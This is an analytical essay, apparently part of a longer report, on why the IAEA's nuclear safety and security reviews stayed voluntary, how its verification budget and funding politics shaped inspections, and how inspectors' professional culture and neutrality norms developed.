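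The five nuclear-weapon states mostly don't have to live under the safeguards rules they help write, so they have less reason to keep those rules mild. This is another drawback for anyone who wants an inspectorate to stay narrow. In the Protocol negotiations, much of the restraint came from countries whose own industries would bear the burden. The agency had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, with verification. The final text requires routine reports only on exports, and Rosenthal and colleagues note that nobody systematically verifies them.

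## Why nuclear safety and security reviews stayed advisory

Besides safeguards, the IAEA works on nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and nuclear security (preventing theft and sabotage). The same Board and Director General oversee all three. The Chernobyl accident of 1986, a shock at least as great as the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, forced more than 116,000 people from their homes and spread radioactive material across Europe. Yet no general treaty obliges a state to let the agency inspect the safety of its reactors or the guards around its plutonium.

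### Standards, invited missions and national reports

The agency's Statute provides for some compulsory safety checks. Under Article XII, the agency can set health and safety measures for projects it supports, and its inspectors can check that the operator follows them. The NPT later made safeguards a general duty, but no treaty did the same for safety inspections.

Elsewhere, the agency's safety standards are recommendations. They carried little weight, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, an April 1988 report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Only nine of the countries that answered a 1983 IAEA survey had officially endorsed the power-plant standards or made them a regulatory requirement. Three of the nine had no working nuclear power plant, and none was a nuclear-weapon state.

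The agency also sends review missions, but only when a government invites them. Since 1982 it has offered operational safety reviews, in which a team of experienced people, often managers from other plants, spends about three weeks at a power station. The team compares the station's maintenance, training and emergency planning with good practice abroad, but doesn't check whether the station complies with national law. In the programme's early years, the team's report was confidential and not binding. A separate kind of mission reviews the national regulator.

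By September 1991, IAEA safety review teams had reviewed 61 of the world's 412 operating power reactors, or 15 per cent, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991). The host country chose the reactor, so a government could keep reviewers away from its worst one, and the agency did little to check whether countries followed its advice. GAO recommended that the agency have more say in choosing reactors and routinely follow up on its reviews.

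The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 was the first treaty to deal directly with the safety of civil nuclear power plants. It obliges each party to have a legal framework and a regulator, assess its plants and prepare for emergencies. Every three years or so, each party reports on how it has met these duties. The other parties question the report at a meeting in Vienna, but nobody visits a plant to check it. The IAEA calls this an "incentive" convention because it depends on governments wanting to look good in front of their peers.

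### After Chernobyl

The Soviet government took two days to notify the IAEA of the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and by then the radiation had spread over much of Europe. Agency experts had never inspected the reactor. Several member states proposed compulsory inspection, and an expert group suggested turning some of the standards into binding minimum rules. Hans Blix, the Director General, thought this might be feasible.

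According to GAO, many governments, including the United States, argued that a compulsory regime would infringe sovereignty, cost a lot and do little good. The United States also warned that states negotiating binding rules would settle on the lowest common denominator. Others worried about the agency's budget. States without nuclear power feared losing technical assistance, while nuclear-weapon states and some others feared that safety work would draw money away from the safeguards inspections the agency already carried out.

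Within months of the Chernobyl accident, governments did agree on two conventions, both about what happens after an accident. One requires a state to give prompt notice of a radioactive release that could matter to another country's safety. Critics complained that this wording allowed the same kind of delay as at Chernobyl, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The convention also doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear-weapon states promised to report serious ones voluntarily. The other convention organises emergency help. Brazil used it in 1987 after a radiation accident in Goiânia, and over the next decade the agency coordinated help in countries including El Salvador and Viet Nam.

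The proposal for binding rules returned in 1991 and led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Its drafters left out explicit reference to the agency's detailed standards, arguing that writing them into a treaty could prevent the standards from improving. That concern is reasonable for fixed technical rules, but it doesn't explain the lack of inspections, since inspectors could have used whatever edition of the standards was current.

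### Fukushima and the word "voluntarily"

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA had reviewed Japan's regulatory system in 2007. In June 2011 Director General Yukiya Amano was still asking for a follow-up mission in 2012.

Amano's main proposal in the same speech, to a conference of ministers in Vienna, was that the agency review one in ten plants, picked at random, over about three years. States would consent in advance for all their plants, so nobody would need to amend a treaty. All member states would see the results, and follow-up missions would check whether the operators had acted on them. Amano argued that operators would take more care if any plant could be chosen for review, according to the IAEA's text of the speech.

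This modest plan worked out at roughly 15 reviews a year for about 440 reactors, so an average reactor would have waited 30 years for its turn. In 1991, GAO had counted six or seven reviews a year. A failed review also carried no penalty beyond the embarrassment of having other governments read it.

IAEA (2011), the Director General's report on the conference, claimed "broad support" for his proposals. Over the summer, though, his staff weakened them in one draft after another:

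| Stage in 2011 | What states would do |
| --- | --- |
| June, Amano's speech | Consent in advance to reviews of randomly chosen plants |
| Draft before 29 August | "Commit to periodically invite" reviews, and host one operational review within three years |
| Draft of 29 August | Be "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" reviews |
| Action Plan, adopted 13 September | The same, with results published only if the state agrees |

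The wording of the August drafts comes from Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011), which also reports that the agency had already dropped random selection and the 10 per cent target. A Western diplomat told Reuters that governments were less willing to act as thoughts of Fukushima faded. That may be true, but less than six months had passed since the accident, and some of the objections dated back to Chernobyl.

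Diplomats gave reporters different accounts of who was responsible for keeping safety reviews advisory. AFP's *Post-Fukushima UN 'action plan' approved* (2011) mainly blames American pressure. An AP report in Claims Journal, *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011), quotes a diplomat who named Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina as the chief opponents and said the United States was comfortable with the result. Both accounts say the United States wanted domestic regulators to have full control of safety. Russia's position is less clear, because the researcher Trevor Findlay, in an interview with the Russian International Affairs Council, credited Russia with interesting ideas about mandatory safety reviews.

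Germany, France, Switzerland and Canada wanted a stronger plan but joined the consensus anyway. Canada told the Board that members would see the plan as a "timid response", and Switzerland called it a considerable step backwards from what many states had wanted in June. In Nuclear Engineering International, Findlay contrasts this with the aftermath of Iraq and Chernobyl, when he thinks the agency made good use of a crisis. This is a little generous to the response to Chernobyl, which greatly expanded the safety programme but didn't make any inspection compulsory.

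### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland tried again in December 2013, this time through the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It proposed a new paragraph requiring countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land for years. Countries would also use these aims to identify improvements at existing plants. This was the expensive part, because more than half of the world's reactors were at least 30 years old.

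At a meeting that ended in April 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and later the agency's Director General, led the preparations. The United States lobbied against the amendment, and Russia and Canada signalled opposition. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* quotes a senior State Department official who compared the amendment to putting a Ferrari engine in a Volkswagen. The United States argued that ratification would take years and that some parties might never ratify, which would leave the convention divided.

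The one-day conference met on 9 February 2015. The amendment could have passed with a two-thirds majority, but the parties had agreed to proceed by consensus, so a few determined opponents were enough to stop it. The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces. The declaration calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants, "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, and coverage of these points in national reports, but it isn't legally binding.

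Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear safety inspectorate (ENSI), called the outcome a success for Switzerland in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved" and that many countries had feared massive costs. The second verdict fits the text better. Russia's delegate was pleased that the convention had kept its "integrity" and avoided a split (Berdennikov, 2015, *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*).

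The fear of a two-tier system was probably sincere, but it can't have been decisive by itself. Governments had tolerated that kind of split in safeguards, where only some states have accepted the Additional Protocol.

### Security

The main security treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which took effect in 1987. It set levels of protection, such as guards and secure storage, for civil nuclear material in international transport, and required states to make theft of the material a crime. Its binding protection levels did not cover material that stayed inside one country.

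An amendment adopted in July 2005 extended the convention's duties to cover material in domestic use and storage, and required states to protect nuclear plants against sabotage. It needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, and as more states joined, the number required rose from 75 to about 100. The amendment took effect in May 2016. It excludes the activities of armed forces on official duty, and it leaves each state to build and check its own defences.

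The agency has offered advisory missions on physical protection since the mid-1990s. A government invites a team of foreign specialists, who study its laws and usually visit a site to look at protections such as barriers, alarms and guards. The government decides how much of their report anyone else may see. Amano said in December 2016 that the agency had also trained more than 10,000 law enforcement officials to detect and prevent nuclear smuggling and had given countries over 3,000 detection instruments, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016).

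### Why states refused inspection

Governments usually defend advisory reviews by appealing to national responsibility. The company that holds the licence has the main duty to keep its plant safe, and the national regulator supervises it. If international inspectors approved a reactor that later failed, the company and the regulator could both blame the inspectors, but the company and its government would still have to pay for the damage. That concern is reasonable for an inspectorate that issues licences, but Amano's reviewers would only have written reports. The European Union also tightened its binding safety rules in 2014, and its members kept their own regulators.

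Secrecy is a better reason for keeping security reviews advisory than for keeping safety reviews advisory. A list of weak points at a plutonium store would be very useful to a thief, and each extra reader adds to the risk. The agency already holds confidential information about the nuclear plants it safeguards, so careful handling could reduce this risk. But governments also refused compulsory safety reviews, which would have revealed much less about guards and alarms, so secrecy can't be the general explanation.

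Cost explains fairly well why the Swiss amendment failed. Bloomberg cites some industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones, so a common rule could have been far more expensive for the Americans. Canada also seemed to be concerned about cost. It complained in 2011 that the agency was asking too little in its reviews, which were cheap, but later opposed the amendment, which could have required costly work on old reactors. Cost is a weak explanation for the defeat of Amano's plan, which would have sent a team to most plants only once in a generation. An embarrassing report could have led to expensive repairs, but the United States objected to the principle of the plan.

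Safety reviews differ from safeguards partly because the country where an accident happens bears much of the damage. According to GAO, the Soviet Union had spent about $5.6 billion on cleanup and resettlement after Chernobyl by the end of 1989. Hungary, Britain, Austria and West Germany together paid their farmers roughly $190 million, about 3 per cent of that. These figures don't cover all the costs, but they show why a government has its own reasons to prevent an accident. Nobody wants a meltdown, so advice from foreign colleagues can improve safety. It would be almost useless against a secret bomb programme, because a government that diverts plutonium does so deliberately and will try to deceive inspectors. The argument is weaker for plant managers, who can save money by postponing repairs and may then have something to hide.

 

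Safety inspection also lacked a bargain like the NPT's. Inspections under the NPT fall almost entirely on countries without nuclear weapons, which were promised help with civil nuclear power in return. In 1991 the five nuclear-weapon states had 245 of the world's 412 operating power reactors, or 59 per cent. A compulsory safety regime would have sent inspectors mostly to the countries with the most influence over the agency, and nobody had much to offer them for accepting it.

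This explanation fits the behaviour of the United States, Russia and China better than the others. France is an exception, since it has nuclear weapons and many reactors but still wanted stricter rules. However, it also exported reactors and was already paying for upgrades at home, so it stood to gain if its competitors had to pay for them too. India and Pakistan also resisted stricter rules, as they had resisted wider safeguards.

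### Where the agency did grow

During the Fukushima accident, the agency could do little more than pass on information that Japan had confirmed. The 2011 Action Plan granted one of Amano's requests by having the agency also analyse emergencies and publish its view of how they might develop. This work required no right of entry, and it prepared the agency for a much larger role in Ukraine.

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Grossi led a team across the front line that September, and the agency has kept staff at the plant ever since, replacing them every few weeks or months. They report on the plant's power lines, cooling water, staffing and nearby explosions. From January 2023, at Ukraine's request, the agency also stationed staff at the country's other nuclear power plants and at Chernobyl.

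Keeping observers in a war zone goes beyond what the agency was designed to do, but it still depends on consent. Ukraine invited the mission, but Russia controls the site and has at times delayed or refused access to parts of it. The Board has repeatedly called on Russia to leave the plant, without success. When drones struck the plant in April 2024, the agency's experts confirmed the damage but did not say who sent the drones. Unlike the chemical weapons inspectorate in Syria, the IAEA has no mandate to identify attackers.

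The agency has had more success as a go-between. In autumn 2025 the plant lost outside electricity for a month and relied on diesel generators to cool its fuel. The agency helped arrange local ceasefires so that crews could repair the lines. Both sides had an interest in avoiding an accident, and the agency was useful because neither saw it as an army or a court.

Japan also invited the agency to review its plan to release treated water from Fukushima Daiichi into the Pacific. In July 2023 the agency concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. Grossi stressed that the decision was Japan's and that the review did not endorse it. The releases began that August, and the agency has monitored them from an office at the site. China still banned Japanese seafood. Under an arrangement agreed in 2024,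 Chinese and other foreign specialists could take their own samples, which suggests that the agency's findings alone had not satisfied China.

Other programmes have little to do with reactors. Rays of Hope, launched in 2022, helps poorer countries obtain radiotherapy machines and train people to use them. Atoms4Food, run with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, promotes techniques such as breeding hardier crops with radiation. NUTEC Plastics uses isotopes to trace tiny plastic particles in the sea and tests radiation as a way to recycle plastic waste. Much of this work depends on voluntary contributions from donors.

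Governments' refusal to give the agency coercive powers partly explains why its reactor safety services grew, but it explains little of the growth in its medical and farming programmes. After Chernobyl, member states that wouldn't accept compulsory inspections paid for more invited missions, and after Fukushima they again chose stronger voluntary reviews. Promoting nuclear uses in medicine and farming has been part of the agency's job from the start, and developing countries were defending their technical assistance in 1986, before anyone had settled the argument about safety inspections. The agency also expanded these programmes in the same decades in which it gained wider access under the Additional Protocol.

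Offering services makes it easier for an organisation to expand, because few governments object to a cancer clinic or a visiting expert they can send home. The agency now works on everything from plutonium to plastic waste, but its power to compel anyone has barely changed. However, an advisory team that needs an invitation to return has a reason to be polite, and the governments whose plants most need criticism may be the least likely to invite it.

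## The budget and staff behind inspections

Donors pay for much of the agency's advisory and medical work, but inspections depend mainly on compulsory dues. Governments have kept the inspection budget almost flat in real terms, so lack of money is a plausible reason the inspectors' job stayed narrow.

### What the money pays for

The version of *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) that the Secretariat submitted to the General Conference puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Verification, which is almost entirely safeguards, is by far the largest programme and gets €171.4 million of this, or 39 per cent of operating spending. Staff costs take up 74 per cent of operating spending across the agency, so a deep cut would soon mean fewer people.

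The verification budget for 2025 was the same. That year the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

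Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, or about 11 days for each of the roughly 1,300 places they covered. The whole verification budget comes to around €12,000 per day in the field, but the budget also pays for laboratories, analysts, instruments and software.

The number of inspectors is less certain. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts it at about 800. Each inspector would then average fewer than 18 field days a year, which seems low for a job that requires travel. The figure probably covers the whole safeguards department, and the number of inspectors is more likely a few hundred.

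### Ten years of flat spending

The figures for 2015 in this table are rounded, and the budgets leave out voluntary contributions.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification budget | about €130 million | €171.4 million |
| The same in 2025 prices | about €167 million | €171.4 million |
| Facilities and other locations | about 1,290 | more than 1,400 |
| Material, in significant quantities | about 200,000 | more than 230,000 |
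| Budget per location, in 2025 prices | about €130,000 | about €122,000 |
| Budget per significant quantity, in 2025 prices | about €840 | less than €750 |

Prices in the euro area rose by nearly 30 per cent over the decade, so almost all of the budget's growth was inflation. Real spending per location fell by about 6 per cent, and spending per significant quantity fell by at least a tenth. The agency was already describing the same pressure on its budget in 2014.

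These ratios show that funding has not kept up with the amount of material, but they don't show that inspections got worse. Much of the new material is plutonium in spent fuel, which reactors produce as they run. Once the fuel is in a sealed store, cameras can monitor a hundred significant quantities almost as cheaply as ten. A reprocessing plant needs far more inspection work than a store, but each counts as one facility. The agency has also deliberately cut visits in countries where it has drawn its strongest conclusion, and the table does not distinguish those savings from neglect.

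Searching for undeclared sites also costs money, but it doesn't increase the number of facilities until someone finds one. The ratios don't reflect lost access either. The IAEA counted more than 3,000 field activities in 2024 and slightly fewer in 2025, although the number of places grew. The closure of most Iranian plants to inspectors probably explains part of the drop.

The agency's public conclusions are another rough guide to whether its resources are adequate. El Balad reports that Massimo Aparo, its head of safeguards, said it was still drawing them despite limited resources. More money would not have filled the gaps that remained. Where the agency drew no conclusion about a state for 2025, it was because the state lacked a safeguards agreement or had an outdated small quantities protocol. It also drew none about the material Iran had earlier declared at several plants, because inspectors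 had lost access.

### Who sets the budget

The Secretariat drafts a two-year programme and a committee of member states reviews it. The Board then recommends a budget, which the General Conference approves. Under the Statute, the amount needs a two-thirds majority in both bodies. If all 35 governors voted, 18 could find a state in non-compliance, but raising the budget would take 24. In practice governments look for consensus, which gives even more leverage to those who want to spend least.

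The Korea Times article traces the long-standing limits on spending to the Geneva Group, a set of major Western contributors that has consulted on the costs of international organisations since the 1960s. In the 1980s the group began to impose zero real growth, under which a budget rises only with prices. A stricter policy, zero nominal growth, holds the budget at the same amount in euros, so inflation reduces what it can buy each year.

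The Secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026–27, with a price adjustment of 3.8 per cent a year. Governments chose zero nominal growth instead. The loss, compared with the original proposal, is

2026: €442.1 million × 0.038 = €16.8 million

2027: €442.1 million × (1.038² − 1) = €34.2 million

The total is €51.0 million, of which about €20 million falls on verification. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the budget committee that repeated budgets of this kind mean real cuts and will not be sustainable, but it supported the 2027 budget update "in the spirit of consensus".

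The IAEA bases each member's share of its regular budget on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, according to the agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The largest payer, the United States, has a base rate of 25 per cent. The poorest members pay 0.001 per cent, and all other members pay about 96 per cent of their UN rate.

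Many developing countries also get a discount, known as shielding, on the safeguards part of their dues. Governments have been phasing it out since the 2000s, and the last group with a discount now pays 88 per cent of its base rate. Thirty-two mostly richer members make up the difference. Even without a discount, a country at the lowest rate owes only about €1,700 a year for safeguards, so if it opposes a bigger inspection budget, its own bill is unlikely to be the reason.

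### The bargain over technical aid

Developing countries want the agency's help with medicine, farming and power, and worry that spending on inspections will reduce that help. They have long insisted that spending on safeguards should not grow faster than technical aid. This is a political understanding, not a rule in the Statute. When governments agreed in 2003 to a rare budget increase above inflation, mostly for safeguards, they also agreed to higher targets for technical aid as part of the same deal.

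The two sides of the bargain, technical cooperation and verification, are now fairly close in size. The agency expects €129.1 million for the technical cooperation programme in 2026, and the regular budget adds €31.1 million for managing it, for a total of €160.2 million. Verification gets €171.4 million. But the agency can bill its members for verification, while most of the money for aid projects is voluntary. The Technical Cooperation Fund, which pays for the core projects, had reached only 72 per cent of its target by the end of October 2025, according to a summary by AllMind, a news service.

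Safeguards take 39 per cent of the IAEA's regular budget, not most of it, as Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) claimed when it complained of the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards". Iran has an obvious interest in fewer inspections, but it is right that aid depends on donors' goodwill, whereas inspections mostly do not.

The bargain makes inspections more expensive for the governments that want them. If they had to match every extra euro for safeguards with a euro of aid, a €10 million increase would cost them close to €20 million. This added expense restrains the size of the inspectorate but does not affect what inspectors may look into.

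### Late payment

Members must pay their dues by 1 January, or within 30 days of the agency's request if that is later. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU replied that more than half of members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors. The Korea Times article names the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the assessed budget, or nearly €200 million. The agency had also run short of cash in 2023, but members paid up the following year.

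The agency has a Working Capital Fund to cover funding gaps. The Secretariat has proposed raising it to a twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, or enough for one month. If the United States paid nothing for a year, the agency would lose three months' funding, and if China also paid nothing, it would lose more than five.

Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can cause serious trouble long before it faces any penalty. The United States has paid its dues to UN organisations late in the calendar year since the 1980s, because its own budget year starts in October. The Korea Times article calls the delays "bullying behaviour", and they may be partly that, but lateness by itself is weak evidence of an attempt to influence inspections.

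The agency evidently kept operating past August, because its inspectors visited Bushehr in September and it reported on Iran in November. But managers who don't know whether they can meet payroll will postpone what they can, and a new instrument is easier to postpone than a visit that a safeguards agreement requires.

### Did scarcity narrow the mandate?

Iran is the best test of whether money limited what the agency could take on. The interim nuclear deal of November 2013 called for much more frequent visits, including daily access to two enrichment plants. The agency had no room for this in its regular budget, so it asked for donations. By August 2015 the extra work cost about €800,000 a month, and Amano, then Director General, warned that the donated money would run out at the end of September. He estimated that monitoring the full nuclear deal would cost €9.2 million a year, which meant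 spending about 7 per cent of the agency's verification budget on a single country.

Governments kept up their donations, and the agency later moved part of the cost into the regular budget. Governments provided this money in the same decade that they held overall spending flat, so the usual budget limits were a choice they could reverse when they cared enough.

This was an easy test in some ways. Six world powers had negotiated the deal, the sum was trivial for them, and Iran had agreed to let the inspectors in. A task that only a few governments supported might have gone unfunded. Since June 2025 the same governments have wanted inspectors back in Iran's bombed plants, but funding has not secured them access.

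Tight budgets seem to have reduced the agency's work more than they narrowed its mandate. Cost did have some effect on the rules, since Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the reporting limits of 1970 were essential partly to keep the system affordable. Tight budgets also limit what the staff can start on their own. With a large reserve, a Director General could launch a new line of inquiry and ask for approval later. Without one, he has to find a government to pay for it first, which restrains the Secretariat but not the donors.

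The 2026 budget shows how much this varies between programmes. All sums are in millions of euros:

| Programme | Regular budget | Technical cooperation | Still to raise | Share from regular budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | 172.4 | 0 | 51.3 | 77% |
| Safety of nuclear installations | 12.2 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 43% |
| Human health | 10.0 | 35.2 | 4.5 | 20% |
| Nuclear security | 7.3 | 0 | 43.0 | 15% |

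(The figure for verification includes €1 million for capital investment.) Governments fund most verification through their dues because the agency has a legal duty to carry it out. Nuclear security, where the agency mainly gives advice, depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions from interested governments. If those donors lost interest, the security programme would nearly disappear, but the core of the inspectorate would survive.

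Verification still depends on donors for nearly a quarter of its planned resources. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article reposted by nuclear-news, argues that governments have used voluntary payments to support the programmes they consider vital while holding down the general budget. It warns that this can give those governments disproportionate influence and weaken the agency's neutrality.

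Some of the help is in kind. The Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that Australia's safeguards support programme, which provides technical expertise, is 45 years old. The European Commission and several EU countries run similar programmes, according to the EU (2026). Technical help is probably the least worrying kind of donation, because a better detector works equally well on the uranium of a donor's allies and adversaries. Money for monitoring a particular country gives donors more influence. The donors to the Iran work chose where the extra inspectors went, although they had no control over the findings.

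## Inspectors' professional norms and charges of political bias

Governments decide how much inspection they will pay for, but IAEA staff in Vienna decide what counts as a reason for suspicion and how strongly to word it. Those decisions depend mostly on what inspectors consider their proper work, and little on treaties or budgets. Until 1991, most inspectors did not think their work included looking for hidden nuclear plants.

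### The culture before Iraq

*Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay 2021) describes the values and assumptions that safeguards staff shared. Officially, the agency prided itself on being an impartial scientific body above politics. It also deferred to member states, though its managers wanted to run inspections without interference. Staff held underlying beliefs that they rarely stated: that no state would deliberately break its agreement, least of all by building a second, secret fuel cycle; that inspectors should not go on a "witch hunt"; and that governments would object if the agency asked for a special inspection.

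Many inspectors had trained as engineers. Findlay thinks they found it more satisfying and comfortable to account for material they could measure than to speculate about material that might not exist. Member states had in effect nominated them, and nobody had picked them for investigative skill. They got little training in the early years, and headquarters filed their reports carelessly.

Some inspectors had doubts about the system. An unpublished study for the US government in 1982–83 recorded a cartoon on one inspector's office wall that compared safeguards to wetting yourself in a dark suit, because "you get that warm feeling but no one seems to notice". Some staff also suspected that if they caught a state cheating, governments or their own managers would press them to ignore it, or at least to delay reporting it.

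The IAEA had some reason to focus on declared material, as John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office, explains in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's later book on the subject. The agency's workload was growing quickly, it had no good techniques for finding hidden plants, and its staff believed that states would not accept a "police-like" operation. They also expected any secret programme to need material from declared plants, where careful accounting would reveal the loss. If that failed, they hoped that national intelligence services would tell them. Both assumptions proved wrong in the case of Iraq, which used uranium it had never reported, while the intelligence services kept much of what they knew to themselves.

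### Close to a taboo

Rudolf Rometsch ran the safeguards department from 1969 to 1978. Findlay quotes his 1994 recollection that the negotiations of 1970 produced "a sort of dogma for field work—if not a taboo" about whether inspections should also aim to detect undeclared facilities. Rometsch remembered the answer as clearly no, and the department designed its inspections accordingly.

This is odd, because the same negotiators had rejected a proposal to write such a limit into the model agreement. In Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), Findlay identifies South Africa as the country that made the proposal. The other negotiators pointed out that a cheating state could then leave things out of its declaration. Yet the head of inspections came away believing that he shouldn't look for what a state had left out.

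One explanation is that governments regretted what they had agreed to once they saw what it would involve, which Findlay calls "buyers' remorse". This fits with an older distrust of international inspectors, which David Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, saw in its first safeguards system, of 1961 (*Safeguards*, 1997). Rometsch's staff may have judged correctly what governments would tolerate, whatever the text said.

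Later recruits did not know this and took the restriction for granted. When Laura Rockwood joined the legal office in 1985, she was surprised that even the lawyers assumed safeguards covered only declared material, and that the agency could not use a special inspection to investigate suspected undeclared material. Roger Howsley, then at British Nuclear Fuels, was similarly puzzled after a week with the agency's advisory group on safeguards, and asked his boss why anyone would divert material they had already declared. His boss tapped him on the head and told him he would understand eventually.

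In 1993 Rich Hooper, who was working on reforms to the system, tried to find out how the restriction had come about. He spent a couple of weeks with Fischer, who had been there for most of it, and concluded that "there is no answer, it just is that way".

### How good is the evidence?

Findlay relies on interviews, oral histories, recorded panel discussions and documents. Most of the witnesses were senior people looking back after Iraq had made the old assumptions embarrassing. They may have remembered their doubts better than their complacency, or blamed a vague "culture" for decisions that individuals made. The 1982–83 study is valuable because it predates the revelations about Iraq. Rockwood's account is also useful because she describes a specific belief she encountered as a newcomer.

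Culture is also hard to separate from formal rules. Besides the limits on access, the agency at that time barred staff from using press reports or intelligence in their conclusions. *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2022) discusses culture after the political and organisational explanations for why the agency missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which seems the right order.

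He writes that the underlying assumptions of today's staff are "simply unknown", although new training, new documents and the emphasis on completeness suggest that attitudes have changed. Only a proper survey could reveal those assumptions, and he has urged the agency to commission one. He found some staff defensive about the subject, although the agency recommends that kind of self-examination to nuclear operators.

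### Keeping the technical apart from the political

The anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun spent 18 months in and around the agency, partly as an intern in the section that trains inspectors. In her doctoral thesis, *Constituting the International Nuclear Order* (2016), she argues that the agency's authority rests on "technical independence", the appearance of making judgements free of politics. Detailed procedures support this appearance, because they leave little room for an inspector's own opinions.

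*Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (Weichselbraun, 2019) shows how this works with the small metal seals that inspectors fix to doors and containers. The metal in a seal costs about $3, but administering it raises the total to as much as $40. Technicians scratch a unique pattern inside each seal and photograph it. Inspectors learn to tie the sealing thread in a particular knot, and there is an error code for a bad one. When a seal comes back to Vienna, technicians cut it open, compare the scratches with the photograph and record whether it was verified.

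If a seal can't be verified, the inspector checks how much material it protected. Below a threshold, commonly a tenth of a significant quantity, nobody worries much. Above it, she reviews camera footage, asks the operator what happened and, if necessary, returns to recount the material. One inspector told Weichselbraun that at this stage "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story". Inspectors start by looking for an innocent explanation, which is sensible when nearly all inspections turn out to be satisfactory. But someone who had tampered with a seal would want them to do the same, so the recount is an important protection.

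Inspectors report whether a seal is intact, and the Board decides what a broken one means. Iran removed seals three times between 2004 and 2006. The first time, in June 2004, the agency reported that it could no longer monitor the equipment effectively, but there was no great outcry. In August 2005 the agency could still monitor the plant after the seals came off, yet the Board called an emergency meeting and found Iran in non-compliance the next month. Iran had by then promised three European governments that it would suspend the work, so diplomats saw the removal of the seals as a breach of that promise. In February 2006 the Board wrote of a "lack of confidence in Iran's intentions". Inspectors had not tried to measure intentions, and the political judgement was clearly made by governments.

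That division is harder to maintain when the agency searches for undeclared plants. *From Accountants to Detectives* (Weichselbraun, 2020) describes a tension between effectiveness and credibility, because detective work finds more but its results look less purely technical. In a summary of her thesis for the blog CaMP Anthropology, Weichselbraun reports that member states have been deeply suspicious of the agency's analysts, who study a country's science and industry for signs of weapons work. She told Ballesteros (2020), in *Anna Weichselbraun on Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors*, that one of the main reasons for the controversy is that the analysts' methods resemble those of national intelligence services.

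The analysts' central concept is the "plausible" path to a bomb, a word the agency chose because listing every possible path would never end. But what seems plausible depends on the engineer, and some states that sought weapons picked methods the agency had dismissed as outmoded. Weichselbraun also found that inspectors accept uncertainty more easily than diplomats do.

She also argues, more radically, that neutral procedures make the division between nuclear "haves and have nots" look like a technical fact. This is a fair point about the treaty, which is unequal however honestly inspectors apply it. But it is little reason to prefer inspectors who use their own judgement about which states deserve scrutiny.

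### What keeps the norm in place

The Statute requires the Director General to hire first for efficiency, technical competence and integrity, and then to pay due regard to members' contributions and to geography. Governments therefore have an interest in who gets hired. The staff come from different countries but share technical training, so they often find technical arguments the easiest to agree on.

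Most professional staff have fixed-term contracts, and many leave within about seven years. This prevents an entrenched corps of inspectors from developing its own agenda. But staff who expect to return to a ministry or laboratory at home have a reason not to offend governments. Turnover can also preserve bad habits, since newcomers learn them from colleagues who don't remember how they began. Findlay nonetheless thinks generational change has helped the culture evolve.

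Confidentiality rules forbid staff to reveal what they learn about a country's plants. Without these rules, states would be much less willing to admit inspectors. The rules also stop a zealous inspector from bypassing governments and appealing to the public. According to Findlay, secrecy helps the Secretariat keep member states from second-guessing its work, but makes it harder for supporters to defend the agency against unfair attacks.

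Safeguards reports use standard wording. The agency writes that it "found no indication" of undeclared material, or that an explanation is "not technically credible" when another organisation might call it a lie. Readers have to know these conventions to see how serious some sentences are. The standard phrases protect inspectors from the accusation that they treated one country more harshly than another, because anyone can compare the wording.

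States can also refuse individual inspectors. This affects even inspectors who are never refused, because one known for being difficult could lose access to the countries where difficult questions are most useful. In 2006 Iran reportedly asked the IAEA to remove Chris Charlier, the Belgian who led the agency's inspections there, from that role.

### UNSCOM and the intelligence services

The most serious charge of bias concerned UNSCOM, the separate UN commission that dealt with Iraq's non-nuclear weapons. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments, and Iraq complained for years that it was full of spies.

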